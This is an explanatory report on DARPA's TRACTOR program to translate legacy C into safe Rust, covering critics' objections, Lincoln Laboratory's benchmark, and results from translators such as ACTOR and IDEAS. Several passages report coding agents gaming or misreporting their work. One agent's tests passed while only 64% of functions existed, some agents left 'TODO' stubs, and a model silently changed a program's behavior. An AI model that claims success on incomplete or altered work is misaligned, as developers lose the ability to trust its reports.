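# The debate over whether DARPA's TRACTOR program can translate C into safe Rust

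## What TRACTOR set out to do and how programmers received it

TRACTOR, short for Translating All C to Rust, is a program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US Department of Defense agency that funds high-risk research at companies and universities. It aims to convert old programs written in C, a language from the 1970s, into Rust, a newer language whose compiler rejects many of the errors that attackers exploit in C. DARPA announced the program on July 31, 2024, and six teams began work in June 2025. Much of the world's software, from phones to spacecraft, is still written in C. The Department of Defense has more old C than most organizations because it keeps its systems in service for a long time.

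### Memory errors in C and what Rust does about them

A program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes memory that it should not. C leaves that to the programmer. Wallach, in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, a set of slides about TRACTOR, illustrates the danger with a password check. Dan Wallach is the computer scientist who manages the program at DARPA. Shortened, and with the variables renamed, the check looks like this:

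```c
char typed[8];
int allowed = 0;
strcpy(typed, argv[1]);
if (strcmp(typed, "s3cr8tpw") == 0) allowed = 1;
if (allowed) puts("Welcome!");
```

The first line reserves a buffer of eight bytes to hold what the user types. The function `strcpy` copies the input into the buffer byte by byte until it reaches the zero byte that ends every C string, without checking whether the input fits. A longer input runs past the end of the buffer into the memory next to it. If `allowed` is stored there, it stops being zero and the program lets in a user who typed the wrong password. Even the right password is one byte too long, because its eight letters and digits need a ninth byte for the terminating zero, but a programmer could run this code for years without noticing the bug.

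This error is a buffer overflow. Another common one is use after free, where a program returns a piece of memory to the system and later uses it through an old pointer (a stored memory address). According to figures Wallach cites, about 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Google Chrome and Microsoft Windows involve memory errors in C or C++.

Both errors are undefined behavior, meaning operations for which the C standard sets no result, so the compiler may do anything with them. It may place `allowed` before or after the buffer, so the same source code can be exploitable on one machine and harmless on another. Where C code has undefined behavior, a translator has no official meaning to carry over.

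Rust prevents overflows by keeping track of each array's length and stopping the program if it tries to reach past the end. To prevent use after free, the compiler rejects any program that breaks Rust's rules of ownership and borrowing. Each value has one owner, and the program frees the memory when the owner goes out of use. Other parts of the program may borrow the value, either many of them at once to read it or a single one to change it, but no borrow may outlast the owner. Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* that this suits the jobs C does, because Rust needs no garbage collector (the background process that languages such as Java use to reclaim memory) and so its speed stays predictable.

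Rust has the keyword `unsafe` for tasks that do not fit the rules, such as talking directly to the operating system or calling a C library. Inside an `unsafe` block, a programmer may follow raw pointers, as in C, and the compiler does not check that they are valid. Wallach calls this an "escape hatch" in IT Brew's *DARPA wants automation to cut costs of rewriting legacy C code*, where the reporter adds that programmers can search for the blocks. A mistake inside one is still undefined behavior. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, a post by one of the program's teams, therefore states that memory safety is guaranteed provided that neither the program nor its dependencies use `unsafe`.

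Translating C into Rust is therefore easy if any kind of Rust will do. C2Rust, a translator that works by fixed rules, has done it for years. Okhravi and colleagues show its output for a "Hello World" program. Where a Rust programmer would write three lines, C2Rust produces eleven, which call C's own printing function from inside `unsafe` code. *Translating C to Rust* (Larson, 2025) presents the tool as only a first step, because its output passes the original program's tests but is C-like and has none of Rust's protections. It has still been useful. The developers of rav1d, a video decoder in Rust, started from a C2Rust translation.

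Another small program in Wallach's slides shows the difficulty more clearly. It greets the user by a name given on the command line. If the user gives no name, the C version reads memory it should not and can crash. C2Rust's version crashes too, and Wallach labels it "bug-for-bug compatible". His handwritten version prints a greeting with an empty name, which makes it a better program but not a faithful translation of the C.

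### The program

DARPA's official program page, *TRACTOR*, sets the goal as "the same quality and style that a skilled Rust developer would produce" and says this would eliminate the whole class of memory-safety vulnerabilities found in C programs. C2Rust's output would eliminate none of these vulnerabilities, so TRACTOR has to produce mostly safe Rust to be worthwhile. The style requirement goes beyond safety, because somebody will have to maintain the code.

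The headline of DARPA's 2024 announcement, *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities Once and For All*, allows no exceptions, but the text refers only to "substantially automating" the translation. Wallach told IT Brew that organizations cannot afford to pay people to rewrite all their old code, and that a "hypothetical 99% automatic conversion" would cut the cost by a factor of 100. That estimate assumes the last 1% would cost no more per line than the rest, which seems optimistic because the remaining code would presumably be harder to translate. The slides quote an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines. By September 2026, Okhravi and colleagues were calling full automation "an aspirational goal" and human judgment essential.

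TRACTOR covers C but not C++. Slashdot's *DARPA Wants to Automatically Transpile C Code Into Rust* quotes Wallach telling the technology news site The Register that the Linux kernel was "explicitly out of scope" for technical reasons. The slides list buffer overflows and use after free among the errors that safe Rust would eliminate, but exclude attacks such as Spectre, which exploit the processor's timing.

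Wallach proposed a replacement for C in December 2022, a year and a half before DARPA made the idea public. DARPA responded in March 2023 by asking for a start date. After the announcement, prospective bidders met on August 26, 2024. The agency issued the formal call for proposals in September, as *Military researchers ask industry for ways of translating legacy software automatically* (2024) reported in Military & Aerospace Electronics. Bids were due in November, and the program started in June 2025.

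Wallach describes the six teams as taking very different approaches, some based on machine learning and others on programming language theory. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) reports that one team, made up of researchers from Wisconsin–Madison, Berkeley, Edinburgh and Illinois, has a $5 million award. Aarno Labs (2025), a Boston company working with MIT, announced a system that first analyzes what a C program does with its data, then restructures the C and translates it in stages. The software company Galois leads another team, and its *CRISP & CLEAR* describes a translator in which symbolic analysis guides and prunes the rewrites that a language model suggests, and a separate tool that checks the Rust against the C. All three plans involve more than giving C to a chatbot and accepting its output, which is how many early critics imagined the program.

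MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research center where Okhravi and colleagues work, is DARPA's independent evaluator for the program. It builds the C programs that the teams must translate. These include batteries of tens of small test cases, each battery harder than the last, and a few larger "milestone projects" that resemble real software. The laboratory releases some test cases six months before an evaluation and keeps others hidden. It scores the translations, in rough order of importance, on whether they behave like the original, whether they are safe, how fast they run and whether they are idiomatic (written the way an experienced Rust programmer would write). By September 2026 it had released two batteries and three milestone projects.

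### The reception in August 2024

In DARPA's announcement, program manager Wallach said that anyone could paste C into a chatbot and ask for safe, idiomatic Rust, and that the result was "often very good, but not always". Most coverage repeated this remark. Wallach also told IT Brew that the models sometimes "hallucinate incorrect answers". Wallach thus conceded from the start that language models were unreliable and made that unreliability the research problem.

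The outside experts reporters interviewed were mostly favorable. Peter Morales, chief executive of Code Metal, told The Register that the plan was "very sound in terms of the viability of getting there", but called it "a DARPA-hard problem" because of the number of unusual cases a translator would meet. Code Metal sells automatic code translation and had just raised $16.5 million, so Morales had reason to want the idea taken seriously. Jim Purtilo, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland with no such stake on record, expected a good payoff "over the long haul" in ClearanceJobs' *Rust to the Rescue* (2024). Purtilo thought the conversion itself would expose hidden defects, but expected the larger gain to come later, when people extend old code without knowing what its original programmers assumed about memory.

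Programmers on public forums were harsher, and some of the harshest were Rust users. In the Rust users' forum thread *DARPA: Translating All C to Rust*, one poster predicted "a giant failure". Another called a language model a "stochastic black box" and thought letting one translate critical code was a terrible idea. A third worried that Rust's reputation would suffer if the program left behind billions of lines of faulty Rust that nobody understood. On the Linux news site LWN, a commenter named viro replied to anthm (2024) in *Proper Community Engagement* that the output would be unmaintainable and "certain to be unsafe". NYKevin answered with a long defense of Rust's borrowing rules but still found DARPA's goals "(at best) extremely ambitious".

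C and C++ developers often argued about Rust itself and said little about translation. *FreeBSD considers Rust in the base system* (Brockmeier, 2024) describes how news of TRACTOR revived a dormant dispute among the developers of FreeBSD, an operating system written largely in C. Warner Losh wanted Rust's supporters to show first that they could fit it into the project's build process. Poul-Henning Kamp recalled how badly an earlier adoption of Perl had gone. In *We rise and we fall together*, Waterloo (2024) posted a link to the program on a mailing list for C++ proposals, and one reply dismissed the approach as "more driven by memes and fad than anything sensible". But not everyone defended the language they worked in. One of the angrier defenses of Rust on Slashdot came from someone who claimed 26 years of professional work in C and C++ and compared resistance to Rust with resistance to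 helmet laws.

Most of these critics wrote under pseudonyms, so a reader cannot tell which were compiler engineers and which were hobbyists. They were also judging something that did not exist yet. The most-liked post in the Rust forum thread, with 23 likes, pointed out that DARPA had so far only invited people to a meeting, and had neither funded anyone nor required anyone to use a language model. Other posters defended the program as a long shot that only a government can afford, though one defender misjudged its scope and gave a translated Linux kernel as an example of success. Professional researchers were skeptical too. On the blog kirancodes.me, a programming-languages researcher wrote with some irony of the "entire cottage industry" of papers and companies around C-to-Rust translation.

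Josh Aas, whose project Prossimo funds memory-safe replacements for widely used internet software, takes a more practical position. *Compatibility with C is Key for Memory Safe Software* (Aas, 2025) recommends replacing C one component at a time and keeping each replacement callable from the C around it. Its examples include Rust for Linux, which brings Rust components into the kernel that Wallach had excluded. Aas published the piece in the month TRACTOR began, but it does not discuss the program.

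Programmers raised four objections in these discussions. Some posters argued that C source code does not record facts that safe Rust needs, and a later Rust forum thread, *DARPA TRACTOR program*, singled out array sizes. Many others thought language models would introduce subtle errors into code that had worked. LWN readers replying to roc (2024), in *Decouple the actions*, asked what it could mean to prove a safe translation equivalent to a C program that contains memory errors. Several Slashdot commenters thought that an AI capable of such translation should instead find and fix the bugs in the C code.

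## Whether C code determines a safe, idiomatic Rust program

*Humanity is stained by the sins of C*, an essay by kirancodes, gives the fullest statement of the objection that C lacks facts a Rust translator needs. It calls TRACTOR's task "fundamentally ill-formed", which means that no correct translation exists, rather than that one is difficult to find.

The argument is that C code specifies more than its author intended, and that a translation preserving all of it would have to be unsafe Rust. A translator that produces safe Rust must therefore leave some of it out, which means guessing which parts the author cared about. Nobody can then prove that the guess was right, because Rust has no complete formal semantics (a mathematical definition of what every program does).

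### The examples behind the argument

One example in the essay is a loop that counts from 0 to 9 and stores each number in an array. The C version begins `for (int i = 0; i < 10; i++)` and the Rust version begins `for i in 0..10`. In C, `i` is an ordinary variable with an address in memory, so the loop body could pass that address to a function that changes `i` to skip ahead. In Rust, each pass through the loop takes the next number from a range, and nothing in the body can alter the count. The Rust translation is correct only because the body of this C loop never changes `i`.

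A second example adds up a linked list, a structure in which each item holds a value and a pointer to the next item. With the names changed, the C looks like this:

```c
struct node { int value; struct node *next; };

int total(struct node *n) {
    int t = 0;
    for (; n; n = n->next) t += n->value;
    return t;
}
```

C2Rust keeps the pointers, so its version is unsafe. A Rust developer would write `list.iter().sum()`. kirancodes argues that this difference matters for safety, because Rust prevents memory errors largely by having programmers use abstractions such as iterators, whose types enforce the rules. A translator therefore has to recognize that the loop traverses a list. It also has to determine things that the C `struct` declaration doesn't specify, such as whether two lists share their last few items or a list loops back to its own start.

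A commenter on Slashdot made a similar point in 2024 with the expression `*((arr + i * M) + j2)`. This probably reads row `i`, column `j2` of a table stored row by row, with `M` entries per row. The C code specifies only a distance from the start of `arr`. Safe Rust needs the table's length, and readable Rust would treat the data as a table. If `j2` is ever as large as `M`, the code reads from a later row, which could be a bug or a deliberate shortcut. The commenter expected an AI to "always have to make guesses" about such code. Someone replied that hardly any C programmers can write or understand it these days, but TRACTOR is aimed at old software.

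### How much a translator can recover

These examples don't fully support the argument. A translator can check whether a loop body takes the address of `i`. If it does, a Rust programmer can keep `i` as an ordinary variable, count with a `while` loop and pass the function that changes `i` a mutable reference to it, all in safe Rust. C2Rust's output for another loop in the same essay is such a `while` loop, and kirancodes agrees that it is safe. The translator has to guess only if the function keeps the pointer after it returns, or if the function's source code is missing.

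The essay's example of a function that swaps two integers is harder. The C version takes two pointers, and the natural Rust version takes two mutable references. A C caller may pass the same variable twice, which harmlessly changes nothing, but Rust's compiler rejects the equivalent call. Whether any caller passes the same variable twice depends on the rest of the program and, for a library, on callers the translator may never see.

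Fully preserving C code does not require unsafe Rust, at least if the code has no undefined behavior. Chen, Coughlin and Bond (2026), in *&inator*, point out that safe Rust can implement any C interface if every pointer becomes an `Rc<RefCell<T>>`. `Rc` lets several parts of a program own the same value and frees it when the last owner is gone, so values that own each other in a cycle are never freed. `RefCell` checks borrows at run time instead of compile time, so the program may stop with an error when two borrows conflict.

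Chen and colleagues built a tool that looks for simpler types wherever the C program allows them. In their linked-list example, the main program keeps a second pointer into the middle of a list while it changes the list. Rust's ordinary borrowing rules forbid the obvious translation, so the tool gives the list items shared owners and run-time checks. To choose the types, it needs the whole program or, for a library, tests that use the library. It takes several hours on a few thousand lines of C, and it does not yet handle multithreaded programs or fully support function pointers.

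Other researchers treat the missing facts as recoverable. Larson, who sums up the problem as "C is implicit where Rust is explicit", proposes to analyze which pointers a program writes through or frees, and to run the program to see whether a pointer is ever null. A test run can establish only that the pointer was not null on those inputs. Intel gives an example in which the missing fact was elsewhere in the source. A C data structure had a field of type `void *`, a pointer that does not record what kind of data it points to, but one function converted the field to a pointer to a hash index before using it. When Intel's tool included that function in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the right Rust type in all ten attempts.

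*Scylla* (Fromherz and Protzenko, 2024) requires more work from programmers. It translates pointer arithmetic into operations on slices, which are views of part of an array that carry their own length. It accepts only well-structured C, so the programmer has to rework the original until it qualifies. This avoids guesswork, because the programmer can decide what the code is for, but it gives up some of the automation that made TRACTOR attractive.

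Rust does lack a formal semantics. According to *End-to-End Executable Rust Specification*, a plan the Rust Project has accepted, the official definition of Rust is a document in English, and replacing it is expected to take several years. Nadrieril (2026), the developer behind the plan, wrote in June that Rust was "not close to having" an end-to-end executable specification. MiniRust, the part that defines what a simplified Rust does when it runs, was by then "pretty much done".

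This gap matters less than kirancodes suggests. In *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) got around it by comparing the programs in an intermediate language that C and Rust compilers share, and proved 486 of 519 translations correct. Tests can provide evidence too. Anyone can run both programs on the same input and compare what they print, although kirancodes dismisses easy empirical tests because the programs compile to different binaries.

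Even if a complete semantics established what the C and Rust programs do, a translator would still have to decide how to handle behavior that the programmer never intended.

### The password program

Wallach gave the password check described earlier to Google's Gemini, asked for safe, idiomatic, simple Rust, and judged that the model "did the job perfectly". The Rust version compares the user's input with the stored password and prints the welcome if they match. It has no buffer to overflow, so it rejects users whom the C version can let in by mistake. If the user types nothing, the C version passes `strcpy` a null pointer and will probably crash, while the Rust version exits quietly.

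So the two programs behave differently, but Wallach can still call the translation perfect because the programmer's intent is obvious. The model's translation depended on a correct guess about that intent, and kirancodes says a translator must make such guesses.

The C standard would not have helped it. Since even the right password overflows the buffer, the standard defines the program's behavior only for inputs of up to seven characters, and for all of those the program prints nothing. A Rust program that did nothing would therefore match the C wherever the C's behavior is defined. It would also count as correct under Kim and colleagues' definition, which allows the Rust to do anything where the C's behavior is undefined. A reader infers the program's purpose from the variable names and the word "Welcome!".

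Other programs contain fewer hints. In *Agentic C to Rust translation*, Schesch and Ernst examine the tests failed by ACTOR, an agent-based translator they developed with TRACTOR funding. One C program accepted an empty city name, but the Rust version did not. Another printed its whole input when the search pattern was empty, whereas the Rust version asked for a new pattern. Schesch and Ernst find the Rust behavior arguably better in both cases. But the C programmers never specified whether the original behavior was essential or accidental, and Schesch and Ernst call correctness "unknowable" because it depends on what the programmers intended.

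### Lincoln Laboratory's working definition

MIT Lincoln Laboratory needed a testable definition of a correct translation. Okhravi and colleagues call a translation correct if, on every test input, it gives the same output, error messages and return code as the C program, or, for a library, the same resulting data. They compare the translation with the C program as the clang compiler builds it on the laboratory's own machines. "C means what LLVM does", they write, referring to the compiler software that includes clang. If undefined behavior reliably produces a certain output in that build, the Rust should produce it too.

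By that rule, Gemini's translation is wrong for any overlong password that reliably opens the C program. The automatic scoring would miss this because the laboratory flags test inputs known to trigger undefined behavior, and its tools skip them. For this program, the flagged inputs should include the correct password. That would leave only inputs on which the C program prints nothing, so the do-nothing translation would get a full score. This case is extreme, but it shows how much of a program's behavior can go untested when the bug is in its main path.

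The laboratory assesses undefined behavior separately and less formally. A translator may preserve the undefined behavior, add error handling, or write safe Rust and let its run-time checks stop the program. Okhravi and colleagues say the best choice is unclear, but they consider silently changing an application's behavior "without developer intervention" the most dangerous. Preserving the undefined behavior is better in their view, since the translation at least matches the original.

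Wallach praised a translation that made such a change. Anyone who asks for safe Rust is arguably already asking for the overflow to be removed, but not for the translator to choose what the program should do instead. Here the model chose without telling anyone. Reporting the change would satisfy both views, since any developer would approve this fix at once. The empty city name would take longer to approve, because someone would have to find out whether other software depends on it.

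The laboratory's definition answers the essay's complaint that the field has "no notion of correctness", and it requires neither a formal semantics nor a theory of what the programmer meant. But it covers only the inputs somebody thought to test, and it ties the meaning of a program to one compiler. It also allows more than one Rust program to pass, including both C2Rust's output and a careful rewrite by hand, so the laboratory scores safety and style as well.

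For style, it counts compiler warnings and complaints from Clippy, Rust's standard checker for questionable code, and adds a review by people. Before grading, the reviewers agree on how a skilled Rust developer would have translated the C. They then give 1 to 5 points for each of six aspects:

- project structure
- ownership and data flow
- error handling and unsafe code
- types and abstractions
- control flow
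- interface, naming and documentation

The rubric's scores run from 1, for code a reviewer would reject outright, to 5, for code that could serve as a teaching example. It treats adding up values in a loop where `.sum()` would fit as a mark of level 1, which supports kirancodes's view of the linked list. Using `RefCell` at the first sign of shared data is also a mark of level 1, so the all-purpose safe translation described by Chen and colleagues would score badly. Poor style can still be acceptable when it keeps the translation faithful. For example, Okhravi and colleagues accept a typed-out value of pi, against Clippy's advice, where the output must match the C program's to the last byte.

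### How closely the benchmark resembles real C

The first battery consists almost entirely of programs that fit easily into Rust's type system. They allocate no memory at run time, do nothing in parallel and use pointer arithmetic only within arrays and command-line arguments. They are also short, by Schesch and Ernst's count averaging 31 lines for programs written for the benchmark and 65 for those taken from real projects.

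The second battery is a much better test of the objection. Its programs allocate memory in one function and free it in another, change the same data through several pointers, store pointers to functions, and reinterpret stored data as a different type. The programs written for the battery average 241 lines, and those taken from real projects, such as a JSON parser and image decoders, average 524. A few come from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entries are deliberately hard to understand from their source, so a translator that relied on what code appears to mean could easily get them wrong.

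The second battery still has no concurrency, inline assembly (processor instructions embedded in the C) or cyclic ownership. Okhravi and colleagues say the laboratory "heavily edited" programs to keep such features out. In cyclic ownership, items refer to each other in a circle, as in a list where each item points to both the next and the previous one. Such lists are common in C but awkward to write under Rust's ownership rules.

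Even the largest test program differs from the version people use. For its third milestone project, the laboratory used libgit2, a library version of the Git version-control system. At around 100,000 lines, it is far bigger than anything else in the benchmark. The evaluators modified it heavily and removed its internal memory pool, a stock of memory that the program manages itself. Okhravi and colleagues chose libgit2 partly because its data structures contained no cycles after these changes.

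Starting with easier programs is reasonable, but the excluded programs happen to include several of the cases where the essay's argument is strongest. The good results so far come from single-threaded C with tree-like data, and someone had to edit much of that code before it was translated.

### Unsafe code at the C interface

ACTOR's output for the benchmark contained 14,791 unsafe constructs in 56,258 lines of Rust, about one for every four lines. Schesch and Ernst sorted them by cause. The largest groups were raw-pointer types in function signatures and conversions (5,957), pointer arithmetic (3,931) and conversions of C strings and pointers (2,194). Another 1,648 came from keeping function names and data layouts compatible with C.

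Schesch and Ernst mainly blame the benchmark. Most of its programs are libraries, and C programs must be able to call the translated library as they called the original. A C caller passes raw pointers, which only unsafe Rust can dereference. They say this requirement directly caused nearly 2,000 of the unsafe constructs and indirectly caused most of the others, where the code uses values received through the interface. On CRUST-Bench, which requires no C interface, only 1% of ACTOR's code was unsafe.

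The required interface cannot fully explain the unsafe code. The paper gives no count of the unsafe code that the interface causes indirectly, and a translator could convert a pointer and a length into a safe slice on arrival and use safe code from there on. ACTOR's translations of SPHINCS+, a digital signature library, contained 64%, 25% and 6% unsafe code with three different coding agents, although the interface was the same each time. The 6% version failed most of its tests, but the 25% version passed 116 of 128. CRUST-Bench is also an imperfect comparison, because people had already written the Rust function signatures, which settled many of the questions about ownership that C leaves open.

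Okhravi and colleagues found that one team's translator had written a safe version of a function and an unsafe wrapper for C callers, but the wrapper contained a full copy of the logic instead of calling the safe version. Counting unsafe operations cannot distinguish this wrapper from one that C compatibility requires, so the laboratory also describes the unsafe code in words.

In 2024 a Slashdot commenter who had used Rust extensively expected that unchanged C interfaces would leave "unsafe chunks all over the place". The commenter proposed keeping an unsafe interface for existing C callers and offering a safe one to new Rust code. Intel's TRACTOR tool, IDEAS, has a similar design. The core of each translation begins with an instruction that makes the compiler reject any unsafe code. C callers reach the core through wrappers, which may be unsafe. Ordinary software generates each wrapper's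 signature, and a language model fills in only the body. Developers can delete the wrappers once no C code needs them.

IDEAS translates one function or data structure at a time. If the model cannot produce safe Rust that compiles within a set number of attempts, the tool stops and delivers the part it has finished, which can run together with the remaining C. Intel therefore prefers an incomplete translation to an unsafe one. A partial translation would not meet TRACTOR's goal of translating all C to Rust, but an owner of old software may find half a program in safe Rust more useful than a whole one with unsafe constructs in a quarter of its lines.

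Intel's results count against the claim that faithful translations have to be unsafe. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, IDEAS produced translations that passed every test for 73 of 80 projects in the second battery, and 75 when it could use the tests while translating. Those projects contain the shared pointers and untyped data that critics worried about. However, the tests check only defined behavior, and some projects have only one test. Intel also concedes that firmware cannot be translated into safe Rust if it contains assembly or calls low-level hardware libraries.

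The team then tried IDEAS on a command-line program built on libgit2, about 112,000 lines of C, without using its tests. IDEAS produced about 116,000 lines of Rust that compiled and contained no unsafe code. The program could display Git's help text, but the command that reports who last changed each line of a file crashed immediately. The Rust code compared two memory addresses instead of the data stored at them, which the compiler allows because it is memory-safe. The model had also left several file operations as empty stubs. A developer working with an AI coding assistant needed eight hours and about $6.50 in model fees to get the program through its benchmark script.

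## Whether language models preserve behaviour, and what checking requires

As early as 2024, critics of TRACTOR expected failures like the crash in Intel's libgit2 translation. They complained that translation would turn C code with years of testing into untested Rust, and one thought DARPA should push for better tests instead. Others replied that any existing tests could be moved to Rust along with the code.

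Wallach has since conceded part of this. A 2026 slide includes the question of whether anyone still needs TRACTOR now that language models are "increasingly amazing". Wallach answers that evidence of equivalence is "harder still" to produce than a translation, and that old programs often lack good tests. Wallach calls persuading a team to abandon C code it already relies on "a high bar" for TRACTOR.

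Even where tests exist, they may not help much. According to *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025), many test suites in this field exercise little of the code or run it without checking the results. Moving tests to Rust also introduces mistakes. People adapted the C tests of 100 projects for CRUST-Bench, and Schesch and Ernst found errors in 13 of the resulting test suites.

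However, a translator has the original program, which can supply the expected output for any input. In differential testing, a tool runs the C and the Rust on the same inputs and compares the outputs. This makes the lack of old tests less serious than the critics assumed. The difficulty is choosing inputs that would expose a mistake.

### How ACTOR checks its translations

ACTOR gives the whole translation to a coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files, run commands and decide what to do next. The first prompt requires Rust that produces output byte-identical to the C program's. The library version also forbids the agent to fix bugs in the C. The agent compiles its Rust and corrects errors until the program builds.

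A second prompt then starts validation. For a library, the agent writes tests that load both the C and Rust versions, call the same function in each with the same arguments, and compare the results. It begins with low-level functions, works up to the functions that call them, and fixes the Rust wherever the results differ.

The agent chooses all these inputs itself. It has no access to the benchmark's tests while producing or repairing its translation, so their inputs are held out.

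Schesch and Ernst ran ACTOR with three coding agents. The best run, with an agent called Kiro, passed all tests in 325 of 338 cases. Without the validation step it passed 230, and C2Rust passed 204. But 128 of the 338 cases are configurations of one program, SPHINCS+, which makes the totals misleading:

| Translator | All 338 cases | SPHINCS+ (128) | Everything else (210) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
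| ACTOR with Kiro | 325 | 128 | 197 |
| ACTOR with Kiro, no validation | 230 | 36 | 194 |
| ACTOR with Claude Code | 319 | 116 | 203 |
| ACTOR with Codex (GPT-5.4) | 244 | 44 | 200 |
| C2Rust | 204 | 0 | 204 |
| GPT-5.4, single answer | 154 | 0 | 154 |

Outside SPHINCS+, C2Rust does slightly better than ACTOR with any of the three agents. C2Rust fails all 128 SPHINCS+ cases because the library declares a function called `randombytes` in two files with different return types, and C2Rust copies the mismatch into the Rust. ACTOR's agent resolved it. Schesch and Ernst had added instructions to their prompts after early attempts at SPHINCS+ failed, so ACTOR's score on that program partly reflects tuning.

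Validation also helped mainly with SPHINCS+, rescuing 92 of its configurations and only three other cases. Schesch and Ernst offer a plausible explanation: a cryptographic library must get every bit right, so even a simple test exposes an error. In most other programs, a simple test is more likely to miss one. An agent that overlooks an odd feature of the C code probably won't test for it either, and Schesch and Ernst acknowledge that its tests tend to cover the paths it already understands.

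The last row of the table shows the setup closest to the chatbot that critics imagined in 2024. In that setup, GPT-5.4 got 154 of the 210 ordinary cases right. When it worked as an agent that could compile and test its output, it got 200 right. The prompts differed a little, but the gain is too large to dismiss. On CRUST-Bench, ACTOR with Claude Code passed 56 of 87 projects, but only 31 when Schesch and Ernst removed the instruction to compile, fix errors and try again.

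ACTOR with Kiro also passed 56 of those projects, and 82 once it could see the benchmark's tests. Schesch and Ernst inspected the 26 extra projects. In 21 of them, the benchmark expected a result that could not be derived from the C, such as output without the newline that the C program prints. The other five contained real translation errors. Schesch and Ernst at one point use the gap to measure how much the agent's own tests miss, but their inspection suggests that most of it has a different cause.

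### The results of the TRACTOR teams

MIT Lincoln Laboratory publishes the teams' scores separately from the benchmark, on a website that Okhravi and colleagues cite. *ORBIT* (Farrukh, Palit and colleagues, 2026) quotes some figures from the first evaluation report. On average, the six teams passed 82.2% of the programs in the first battery, with individual teams ranging from 48.0% to 98.7%. *ORBIT* dates the report to 2024, which must be a mistake because the teams had not started work by then.

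In Schesch and Ernst's comparison, C2Rust passed all 123 programs from the first battery. The teams may not have been tested on exactly the same programs, but at first they seem to have preserved behavior less reliably than this existing tool. They were attempting something harder, because C2Rust isn't designed to produce safe code. Wallach thought it was too early to call any team a winner or a loser.

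The teams' results differed much more on the laboratory's largest test program, the modified libgit2, which was the only benchmark program of realistic size. According to Schesch and Ernst, the TRACTOR evaluators reported that "only one out of six teams produced something even close to correct", and that team's translator was ACTOR. ACTOR also had the highest score for idiomatic code, 4.2 out of 5 against 3.6 for the runner-up. This account comes from the ACTOR team and omits the number of tests that ACTOR passed, so "close to correct" could describe a translation with a few small faults or one that would still need weeks of work.

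Farrukh and colleagues built a translator and tried it on 13 of the programs that had given the teams the most trouble, and it passed nine. Some of the failures came from Rust functions that closely resemble C functions but behave differently. In one program, the model replaced C's `fputs`, which stops writing at the first zero byte, with Rust's `write_all`, which writes everything it receives. In another, the C function `pow` calculated with 64-bit numbers before rounding to 32 bits, while the Rust function did the whole calculation in 32 bits and gave slightly different answers. A reviewer could easily miss either substitution.

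Agents can also report success before a translation is complete. Farrukh and colleagues asked one, running the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B, to translate a 1,212-line program in a single attempt. The Rust compiled and passed the agent's tests, but it implemented only 64% of the C functions. The agent had written 12 tests, compared with about 450 in the C project, and several passed only because they ran unfinished code. In other runs, agents replaced placeholders with "TODO" comments instead of working code.

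### Re-testing eleven published systems

If a translator repairs its output until the tests pass, the resulting code may pass those tests and few others. Testing on held-out inputs would reveal this, but few researchers report such results.

*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) surveyed 34 translators that use language models and found held-out results for six. Only one team had tested its checking method on translations it knew to be wrong. Hassnain re-tested all eleven systems that came with both the original C and the translated Rust in a form that others could run.

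Fixed scripts generated nearly all the inputs, without a language model. For functions that take whole numbers, the scripts used the largest and smallest permitted values, powers of two and their neighbors, and some values in between. They ran command-line programs with single options and pairs of options, on files that included empty, binary and very large ones. Hassnain then compared every output of the C and Rust versions.

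Hassnain accepted anything the Rust did where the C had undefined behavior. Hassnain counted a difference between the C and the Rust only if tools that detect memory errors and undefined operations reported no problems in the C with two different compilers. The C also had to give the same result at three levels of compiler optimization and under both conventions for storing characters. This standard is more lenient toward translators than Lincoln Laboratory's definition.

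The released translations from all eleven systems included faulty ones. Hassnain found 160 defects, counting each mistake in the Rust once, however many inputs triggered it. Of these, 93 produced wrong output or a crash on ordinary inputs, and most of the rest appeared only on malformed or extreme inputs. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the defective translations. For 81 of those, the released check had never compared the C and the Rust on an input that exposes the defect.

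One example is a function called `buffer_append_n`, translated by a system named His2Trans. The C version takes a buffer, a piece of text and a number, and appends at most that many bytes of the text. The Rust version, shortened here and with the names changed, begins like this:

```rust
fn append_n(b: &mut Buffer, text: &[u8], _n: usize) -> i32 {
    let n = text.len();
```

The second line replaces the caller's number with the full length of the text. If a program calls the function to append one byte of "hello", the C version appends "h" and the Rust version appends "hello". The Rust code is memory-safe and compiles without errors. The compiler would normally warn about an unused argument, but the underscore in `_n` turns that warning off.

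His2Trans had checked this library with 14 tests of its own, none of which called the function. The C project already had a test that did, but His2Trans did not use it. The Rust translation fails that test.

A system called VERT had the most accepted defects, with 48 faulty functions marked as passing in its records. One of them returns 9 for an input of 3 when it should return 15. VERT used a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on many generated inputs. As released, the fuzzer only replayed saved inputs, and 504 of the 506 programs came with none. VERT also used a model checker, which tries to prove a property for all inputs within set limits. Its script gave the C and the Rust different inputs and never reached the line that compares their results. The records do not show how VERT's developers ran the fuzzer for their published results, so they may have tested more than the release suggests.

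In three other translations, the check ran an input that could reveal the difference in behaviour but examined only part of the outcome. One system checked only the exit code of a test program, which indicates success even when the tests fail.

### How much the re-test shows about current translators

ACTOR is the most relevant of the eleven systems because it is recent and DARPA helped pay for it. Hassnain tested the 149 of its 211 translations whose interfaces were simple enough for the scripts, and found defects in 36. Of those 36, 26 had passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

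Many of these defects are minor. Fourteen of the 26 translations differ from the C only in how they read numbers. C's input functions accept a number preceded by a space, and read "3.14" as 3 when reading a whole number. Rust's standard parser rejects both. Nine more translations crash when text is not valid UTF-8 (the standard text encoding) or an expected item is missing. Well-formed input would never expose these differences. An old military system that reads files from other old systems might well expose them, and the people replacing it may not know what those files contain.

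The comparison itself was sound. When Hassnain replayed the inputs recorded for ACTOR's translations, defects appeared only in translations that had already failed. Poorly chosen inputs explain the misses better than any weakness in differential testing does.

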